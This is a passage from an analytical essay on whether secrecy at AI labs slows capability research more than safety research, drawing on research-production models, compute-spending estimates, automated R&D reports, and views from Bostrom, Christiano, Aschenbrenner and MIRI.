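The last explanation is that followers get more or better chips. Meta could copy GPT-3 for a seventh of the original cost mainly because it waited for a new generation of hardware. Chips alone are less likely to explain the present lag, since many developers of open models have far fewer than the leaders. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But these firms can reach the leaders' level of a few months ago without matching their current spending. Epoch AI thinks the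 lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in total compute has not changed much, though it lacks good data on total compute.

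## Estimating what frontier progress would lose without published ideas

Nobody can rerun the past decade without its papers, so any estimate of what publication contributed depends on a model of how research produces progress. Economists have begun to build such models for AI, mostly to study whether AI systems that do research could keep accelerating progress. The same models help show how easily a firm could replace ideas it no longer gets from others.

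### Research as production

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research as a production process. Researchers (L) and the compute they use for experiments (K) go in, and improvements in algorithmic efficiency (A) come out:

rate of improvement in A = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F is the total research effort and θ sets how productive it is. The exponent φ describes whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ allows for the waste when many people search at once. The effort itself is:

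F(K, L) = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a firm with one unit of each input hires 100 times as many researchers without buying chips. Its research effort grows 30-fold if σ is 2 and 10-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, its effort almost doubles, and hiring even more researchers would never quite double it.

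The equation has no term for other firms' papers. But a firm that could no longer read them would have to do more research itself, and what it would need depends on σ. If researchers and compute are substitutes, it could hire more people, but if they are complements, it would also need more compute for experiments, which it would have to buy or take from its training runs.

### One dataset, two answers

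Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the amount of compute that firms give each researcher. If firms minimize their costs, the model implies:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

In this equation, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ% more of it per researcher. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one firm in one year. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

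The second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier model. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a firm can run, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. The regression then has to control for training compute, and σ falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, researchers and experiments would be perfect complements, and adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

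The two versions give different results because frontier models grew so quickly. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used far more of it per researcher, which looks like firms substituting compute for staff. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Firms kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

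The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that estimate of σ reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices. The first estimate is also fragile, dropping to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and staff complements rather than substitutes.

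*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Krajewski and colleagues needed only models far below the frontier to detect the growing advantage of mixture-of-experts designs, but Paino's remark about GPT-4.5 suggests that many small-scale results are misleading.

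### What experiments cost

Epoch AI has estimated how three developers divide their spending on research and development (R&D) compute:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the firms never released. OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the end of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of computation is smaller than their share of spending.

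These shares allow a rough calculation of how much more compute a firm would need to repeat other firms' experiments. Suppose a firm spends 10% of its R&D compute on final runs, and without published results it has to do a tenth more of everything else. It would then need 9% more R&D compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, a firm adds 9% in about three weeks. If it had to do twice as much of everything else, acquiring the extra compute would take between five and six months. If it couldn't expand its compute budget, even the extra tenth would use up nine tenths of the compute for its final runs. The calculation assumes that the firm knows which experiments to run.

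### The argument for rediscovery

Forethought argues that growing compute makes some ideas hard to miss. These are methods whose gains grow with scale, so the gains are easier to see in larger experiments. A big enough gain is visible even when the new method is poorly tuned and people have spent years tuning the established method it has to beat. If a method gives the same gain at every scale, more chips let a firm run more experiments but don't make the gain easier to see in any one of them.

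Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a very badly built one would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so researchers would need less "taste", or judgement about which ideas deserve attention, to see that it was worth pursuing. A late discovery would also bring a larger immediate gain than an early one, so whoever made it would recover much of the lost progress.

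The argument is about policies that would restrict research on algorithms while training runs keep growing, but it applies equally to ideas that a rival withholds. Cottier's best guess, that another developer would have produced equivalents of OpenAI's scaling-law and GPT-3 papers in about six months, also supports the argument.

There is also an economic reason to expect rediscovery. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up. With little compute, they would have had no incentive to look for such methods and no way to test them. An extreme version of scale dependence is:

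capability = min(A, T) · T

In this model, A is the quality of a firm's methods and T is its training compute. As long as A is below T, better methods raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, better methods add nothing until the firm has more compute. If its rivals stop publishing, a firm that already has more good methods than it can use loses nothing at first, while a firm with plenty of chips and older methods loses all the capability it would have gained from the published ideas.

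### Ideas that could take years to find

Recognizing a good idea is easier than having it. A hundredfold advantage is obvious only after someone has built a transformer and trained it on a suitable task. Forethought's argument applies to reasoning training only if that method also depends on scale.

For two years before the Chinchilla correction, firms overlooked a gain that grows with scale, even though finding it took only better-designed experiments. A more unusual idea could well take longer to find, and no model of research predicts how long, because there are too few cases like the transformer to estimate from.

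The loss from such a delay would grow with compute. Suppose a withheld idea gives a rival a tenfold advantage when the rival adopts it, and that this advantage then grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did in Gundlach's fits. If training compute grows fivefold each year, the firm without the idea will be behind by a factor of about 50 after three years and about 140 after five.

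Later ideas may also depend on the missing one. FlashAttention and rotary position encoding are improvements to attention, so a firm that did not know about the transformer could not have used either. It would have fallen further behind even if its rivals had published everything else.

### An illustration

The figures in this calculation are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. The calculation expresses growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) so that the contributions of compute and efficiency can be added together.

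If training compute grows 5 times a year, it contributes log10(5), or 0.70 orders of magnitude. An efficiency gain of 3 times a year contributes 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Suppose that half of the efficiency gain depends on other developers' new publications and disappears without them. Growth in effective compute then falls by 0.24 to 0.94, or by about 20%. In a more extreme case, efficiency improves 10 times a year and 80% of the gain disappears. Growth falls from 1.70 to 0.90, or by about 47%. In general:

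slowdown = f·g_A / (g_C + g_A)

Here g_C and g_A are the yearly contributions of compute and efficiency, and f is the share of the efficiency gain that a firm would lose without published ideas.

This assumes that nobody ever finds the lost ideas. Suppose instead that a firm discovers each one for itself after τ years. The shortfall then grows for τ years and stops at f·g_A·τ, because from then on the firm recovers old ideas as fast as it misses new ones. Its growth returns to the original rate, but it stays behind by a fixed amount. After five years the shortfall in effective compute would be as follows, with the time that normal growth would take to make it up:

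| Lost ideas return | Efficiency 3× a year, half lost | Efficiency 10× a year, 80% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16-fold (12.2 months) | 10,000-fold (28.3 months) |
| After two years | 3-fold (4.9 months) | 40-fold (11.3 months) |
| After one year | 1.7-fold (2.4 months) | 6.3-fold (5.7 months) |

Of the assumptions varied here, the time to rediscovery matters most over five years. Finding the ideas after one year instead of never cuts the loss to a fifth in either column. If half the efficiency gain is lost, raising that gain from 3 to 10 times a year increases the slowdown only from 20% to 29%. Raising the share lost from half to 80% multiplies the slowdown by 1.6. Rediscovery makes no difference over the first year and matters more over longer periods.

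Nobody has measured the share of the gain that would be lost, and it would matter just as much if it were far below half. Barnett's count of outside techniques can't replace that measurement, because the techniques weren't equally valuable. Firms would also keep the gains from ideas that are already public, such as the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. In Gundlach's analysis that lead grows 63% a year, which alone would supply 0.21 of the 0.48 orders of magnitude in the first case. On this rough comparison, new ideas and better data supply only the other 0.27, so losing half of the whole gain, or 0.24, would mean losing nearly all of what is new. Firms would also keep improvements from private data. The 47% slowdown therefore looks like the high end of the possible range.

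Published ideas would matter more if compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts that within a few years the leading firms will use so much of the world's AI compute that their own compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. Quadrupling their compute every year would then require capital spending on AI, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency still improved 3 times, losing half of the efficiency gain would slow the growth of effective compute by 31% instead of 20%.

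The production model gives a rough check on these figures. In the long run, efficiency in that model is proportional to research effort raised to a power r, the return to research. Suppose five equally productive firms had shared all their ideas and then stopped sharing. If r is 1, each would eventually have a fifth of the efficiency it would otherwise have had, a loss of about seven months of normal growth in the first case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, by Ho and Whitfill. At 1.9, each firm would have 1/21 of the efficiency it would otherwise have had. The model treats all ideas as interchangeable, so it leaves out the risk of missing a rare one. It also assumes the five firms had not been duplicating each other's work, so it overstates the loss if they had.

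### Automated research inside firms

AI firms now do much of their research with their own models, which might shorten the time they would need to rediscover unpublished ideas. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but none of the areas measured is fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) run on the firm's main internal platform at any time.

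Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes.

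Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running its models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, and Cunningham and colleagues think spending on this use is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Agents should therefore replace publications more easily when a firm already has a hint, as DeepSeek had after OpenAI announced o1, than when nobody has suggested the idea.

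An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT-style model, a task on which human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run. If they hold more generally, automation will first replace the small refinements, which are the published ideas that a firm could most easily do without.

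Progress on easy problems may also have a limited effect on the whole. If a model needs two processes whose compute costs add, total efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts cost the same and agents make the second almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further savings have to come from the first part.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether automated research could make progress accelerate without more people or chips. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If 1% more research effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after scores had risen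 about 16 points since early 2025. That comes to 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

Both numbers are very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. On the other hand, the 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%.

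If agents cut the time to rediscovery from two years to one, they would halve the loss in the illustration. How much they can do depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. If researchers and compute are substitutes, a firm with tens of thousands of agents could search for many of its rivals' ideas at once, but if they are complements, most of those agents would be waiting for chips to run their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of automated research, omits that bottleneck and studies only when AI labour can replace human labour.

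## What the answer implies about whom secrecy costs more

The secrecy asymmetry, the claim that secrecy costs safety research more than capability research, usually rests on an argument like this:

1. Frontier capability comes mainly from resources that firms own, such as chips, private data and engineering skill.
2. A firm that stops publishing keeps those resources.
3. Safety research needs outsiders who can examine a firm's models, repeat its experiments and dispute its conclusions.
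4. Secrecy shuts outsiders out, so it slows safety research more than capability research.

The counter-argument is that capability researchers read papers too, so secrecy would also slow them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom pointed out that outsiders who cannot see an AI system can make it neither safer nor more effective, so secrecy seems at first to slow both kinds of work equally. But he expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so more openness would mainly speed up other research. By the same logic, less openness would mainly slow other research, including capability research, provided that safety researchers kept sharing.

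### Past debts and present needs

Many defenses of open science point to what firms have already gained from it. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (2024), the journalist Reed Albergotti quotes Josh Albrecht of the start-up Imbue, who said that the most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities. That is true of the transformer, but firms can keep using the transformer even if labs stop publishing. The harm from secrecy depends on how much firms still need new papers.

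*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that frontier labs need few published ideas. GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times as much training compute as OpenAI's first GPT model, and the paper attributes the differences between them to scale. It says the innovations in between were almost entirely in computing infrastructure. But both models were transformers, so comparing them doesn't show how much that shared idea contributed. OpenAI could also read nearly everyone else's research at the time.

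Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that new ideas matter a great deal but that the leading firms produce them in-house. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to frontier algorithms and says the leading firms have stopped publishing their advances. If he is right, progress depends on ideas, but a leading firm loses little through secrecy. However, papers from other firms could matter even if university research did not. Most of the outside techniques that Barnett traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from other companies.

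Aschenbrenner estimates that American firms' secrets could give them an advantage equal to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, if the firms keep them. He assumes that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, with further gains from post-training. From the yearly improvement alone, a tenfold advantage would take two years and a hundredfold advantage four, provided rivals got none of that progress. In 2026, though, open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Aschenbrenner had warned that secrets were leaking and that leaks would erase the advantage, so the short lag doesn't refute him.

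Some ideas spread without a leak because several people have them at about the same time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that it did better if it wrote out its reasoning step by step, and OpenAI staff had discussed this before training the model. But anyone with access to GPT-3 could try this in an afternoon, so the example is little evidence of how soon rivals would find an idea that takes a long series of training runs to test.

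Secrecy also hurts the firm that practises it. Researchers like to publish because papers build their reputations, so Bostrom expected open laboratories to hire the best ones more easily. Strict security also slows work down, and Aschenbrenner thinks American firms should accept a slowdown of about 10% for its sake. A firm may also neglect an idea that outsiders would have developed had they known about it. According to Albergotti, IBM conceived the RISC processor design in 1975 but set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley found out about it five years later and developed it with government money, and practically every smartphone now contains a processor of this type.

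These disadvantages are probably modest for the richest firms, which can pay enough to attract staff anyway. They can also expect other firms' secrets to leak. RAND, an American research organization, notes that a model's parameters can be kept in one secured place, but knowledge of methods is much harder to contain because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI employee's remark that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and suggests that this may help laboratories near each other. Safety researchers at a distant university probably hear less, and they cannot cite rumors in a paper. When secrets leak this way, secrecy may therefore harm outside safety research more than it harms rival firms.

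### One firm or every firm

A firm that withholds its own methods can still read everyone else's. In 2023, Google decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays a Washington Post report. One reason was concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google was by far the largest source of techniques in Cottier and colleagues' count, so its rivals had much more to lose from the change than Google did.

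A firm that stops publishing loses more if its rivals stop too. Suppose five firms each produce a fifth of the field's new ideas. If one stops publishing, it loses nothing and each of the others loses a fifth of the ideas. If all five stop, each loses four fifths, at least until it rediscovers them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers should not justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, but should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". They were writing about research that criminals or propagandists could misuse, but a firm makes the same mistake if it assumes its own silence makes no difference.

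Bostrom was less sure that general secrecy would slow progress. Firms that can keep the profits from their ideas have more reason to invest in research, and the extra spending might make up for the work that secrecy leads them to duplicate. He thought one laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he could not tell whether a rule for the whole field would speed it up or slow it down.

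He was more confident that a closed field favours large groups. In a simple model, an AI system requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular one at rate r. The chance that a group of n researchers finds all of them within y years is:

P = (1 − e^(−r·n·y))^k

Suppose r·y is 0.1 and the system needs three ideas. A lone researcher has about a 9.5% chance of finding each idea and less than a 0.1% chance of finding all three. Ten researchers working together have a 25% chance of finding all three, nearly 300 times higher. If two of the ideas are already public, the lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding the last one and the group has a 63% chance, less than 7 times higher. Bostrom used the model to think about who might build advanced AI first, and he calls it too simple to be realistic. It applies just as well to a safety problem that takes several insights to solve. Outside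 safety groups are mostly small, so they would have the most trouble in a field where nobody shared anything.

The next table gives rough expectations for the case in which firms withhold their methods and safety findings and also restrict outside access to their models:

| What drives progress | Who withholds | Cost to capability research | Cost to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources inside firms | One firm | Almost none | Moderate, because outsiders cannot check that firm's models |
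| Resources inside firms | All leading firms | Small | High, because outsiders can study only models behind the frontier |
| Circulating ideas | One firm | Little for that firm, more for its rivals | Moderate, for the same reason as above |
| Circulating ideas | All leading firms | Substantial, perhaps a fifth of the growth in effective compute | High, and small groups also lose ideas to build on |

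Whether progress depends on published ideas greatly affects how much secrecy harms capability research. It has little effect on how much secrecy harms safety research, because outsiders need access to the models either way. Evidence that published ideas matter would therefore suggest that secrecy harms the two fields more equally, but not that it harms safety research any less. The present situation falls between one firm keeping its work secret and all firms doing so. The leading American firms withhold a good deal from each other, but they can all still read the detailed reports of open developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

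### What outsiders add and what they lack

Bostrom gave two reasons why secrecy might hurt safety research more than the apparent tie suggests. First, people can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. A model that cannot solve mathematics problems will fail a mathematics test, but a team may have no comparable test for whether its model would behave well in a new situation. Outsiders are more likely to notice when the team is being too optimistic. Second, safety benefits everyone, so outsiders will probably devote a larger share of their effort to it than a firm would. Bostrom added that the reverse could be true of an exceptionally altruistic group, because outsiders might dilute its focus on safety, but he warned that most groups will believe they are exceptional.

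He also mentioned a counterargument. If safety research is harder to divide among many people than capability research, a larger pool of contributors would help it less. Firms also have their own safety researchers, who keep their access to models and chips no matter how little the firm publishes. If they could work well alone, safety research would survive secrecy just as capability research does. The third step of the argument therefore depends on whether insiders can find their own mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured how many they miss.

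Even if outsiders are necessary, they may need access to models more than they need papers. GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* describes researchers who dropped whole lines of work because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Some of that work was on behaviour that only those models show. Other researchers could not explain their results because they did not know how the developer had designed or trained the model. A published method would help with the second problem but not the first. Many current evaluations only require sending a model questions and reading its answers, which paying customers can already do, but this may not be enough for future models.

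Compute is a further limit. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI told Albergotti that the university's doctoral students often complain of having too little compute for their theses. Even with a complete account of how a firm trained its latest model, such a student might still be unable to repeat any large part of the training. Open models help somewhat, because anyone can download their parameters and study their inner workings on far fewer chips than training requires. But if a flaw appears only in the newest closed models, outside researchers cannot study it this way until open models catch up.

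Shevlane and Dafoe argue that knowledge makes the most difference to people who can use it but could not have discovered it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mainly helps strong groups that had almost reached it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write their own, and a model's parameters help those who cannot afford to train one. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 from the published research, so the paper was enough for a model of that size. At today's frontier, a paper on training methods is most useful to a rival with thousands of chips, while a university safety group needs the model itself.

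So secrecy about methods alone could well hinder capability research more than safety research, while restrictions on access to models would hinder safety research more. A firm could keep its training methods secret and still let outside researchers test its models thoroughly, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

Secrecy about safety findings is different again, because almost all of the direct harm is to safety. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects what is known about the practice. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and that much of it concerns practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, says that the company publishes most of its work on existential risks. Both could be right, since they describe different work. Steven Adler, another former employee,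 says he met pushback when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers have to convince several colleagues before they publish, and that "strategic" papers on generative AI face a six-month embargo.

A firm may have commercial reasons to withhold such work. It might want to be the only supplier with a reliable model, or to comply with a future law sooner than its rivals. It might also want to avoid publicizing a safety method it considers too expensive to use. The post cites interviews in which people in the self-driving car industry said their companies treat safety data as a competitive asset. But its author thinks ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of what AI firms leave unpublished. Whatever the reason, firms repeat each other's work, and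 outsiders have to guess which problems the firms have already solved.

Firms can also disclose what their models can do without explaining how they built them. Christiano argues for sharing this information, including the results of tests on AI agents. He thinks a better understanding of capabilities could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent, because developers and governments take precautions only against abilities they know about. As a "wild guess", he puts the benefit at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress. People who build models already know roughly what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He also believes recent progress came mainly from scale and general efficiency, which do not depend on detailed knowledge of a model's strengths and weaknesses.

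Christiano also claimed that better agents might be good for safety because they work in steps that people can follow. One commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, but objected that developers would instead train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them harder to check. Developers have since bought large numbers of reinforcement-learning environments for such training, so the objection looks stronger now.

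### When both kinds of research slow equally

Suppose secrecy slows safety and capability research by the same percentage. Models will then take longer to become dangerous, but the share of the necessary safety work finished by that time will be the same as it would have been without secrecy. Several things can change this result.

Slowing safety work and AI development equally also lengthens the gap between them. Suppose dangerous models are 5 years away at the present pace and the necessary safety work would take 6. A firm that wanted to wait for the safety work would have to hold back its model for 12 months. If both slow by 20%, they take 6.25 and 7.5 years, and the firm would have to wait 15 months.

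A growing safety field benefits from delay, however. Bostrom noted in 2017 that the field was probably growing faster than capability research, and that if it would grow anyway, slower progress overall might be desirable. If the number of safety researchers grows at a continuous rate g, the work they finish before dangerous models arrive is:

W = (1 − s) · (e^(g·T/(1 − s)) − 1) / g

T is the number of years until dangerous models arrive at the original pace, and W is measured in years of work by today's field. If the field's growth rate, g, is close to zero, W equals T whatever the slowdown. But if the field grows by half every year and T is 5, a 20% slowdown raises W from 16.3 to 22.9, or about 41%, because the extra 15 months come when the field is largest. Laws and public institutions could benefit in the same way, as long as secrecy did not also keep lawmakers ignorant.

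The timing of the delay matters too. Christiano guesses that a day of technical safety research is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the real problem. He also guesses that speeding up AI agents by one day now would give back about half a day later, since developers would have used up some of the easy improvements. On those figures, the half-day gained later makes up for the day lost now. Secrecy could do the reverse, delaying progress now but allowing faster progress later, when firms rediscover what they missed. Some of the time gained would then have come too early to be of much use.

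Losing the same share of ideas could also slow safety research more than capabilities research. In the earlier illustration, losing half the yearly efficiency gain slowed the growth of effective compute by only 20%, because firms kept buying chips. Suppose safety research depended entirely on shared ideas and lost half its pace. Dangerous models would arrive after 6.25 years instead of 5, but by then safety researchers would have done only about 3.1 years' worth of work at the old pace, instead of 5. This case is extreme, since safety researchers also use chips and better models, but it shows how the asymmetry could hold even if published ideas mattered to both.

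The best argument that secrecy helps safety is that it can preserve the leader's advantage over its rivals, which gives the leader time for safety work. Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer, because developers who share their algorithms differ mainly in compute and data. If a safety measure took six months to build and test after the rest of a system was ready, a leader less than six months ahead would be overtaken if it waited. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none.

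The safety argument for secrecy works only if ideas matter and rivals cannot quickly find them. If compute and private data determine who leads, secrecy adds little to the lead and does little to delay dangerous models. People who support secrecy for safety reasons therefore need much the same premise as those who say it slows capability research. They also have to assume that the leader would use its advantage to improve safety, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

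### Publishing safety work and withholding capability work

A firm could try to avoid the trade-off by publishing only its safety research. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back its findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a weaker claim, made a few months earlier by a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff, that the company published safety work even where this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. Bostrom had recommended a similar division, calling openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it did not reveal too much about other things.

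That condition is hard to meet, because some research improves both safety and capability. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to make models do what people want. It also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, and the profits paid for more capability research. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them at a task, raises the same problem. A comment on *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that firms may not want to publish this research because it is quite useful for capabilities.

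MIRI took this objection further than anyone else. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), its director Nate Soares announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that basic insights into how to build a controllable AI might also show others how to build a more powerful one, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. He thought it would be harmless to publish a safety result like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation without speeding it up. Publishing a result like probability theory might not be harmless, because although it does not classify pictures by itself, it was central to discovering the methods that do.

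Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's own research, which contradicts the premise that safety work needs outside scrutiny. Staff had said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't first have to consider whether each idea was safe to share. He expected secrecy to make recruitment, funding, feedback and collaboration substantially harder, but still to speed up the research significantly overall. His reasoning suited a small group working on early theory, which he compared to Michael Faraday's notebooks before James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. It applies less well to a claim that a particular commercial model is safe, which outsiders could test if they had access to the model.

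Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's decision to withhold research as an experiment that would show the field the effects of doing so, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). By 2024 MIRI was turning to policy and public outreach, according to a reader's comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The effect of secrecy is hard to judge, though, because nobody knows how MIRI's research would have gone if it had published.

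The overlap also gives firms an excuse, because a firm that decides for itself which findings are too useful to rivals can withhold an embarrassing result on the same grounds as a dangerous one. Firms could instead share sensitive work privately. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The published description does not appear to cover methods for dealing with those capabilities. Commenters on *On closed-door AI safety research* also asked how independent the forum is and what it has achieved, and the author conceded that the post had supported the forum more strongly than the evidence justified. Private exchange would reduce duplicated work among the member firms, but it would not help researchers outside them.
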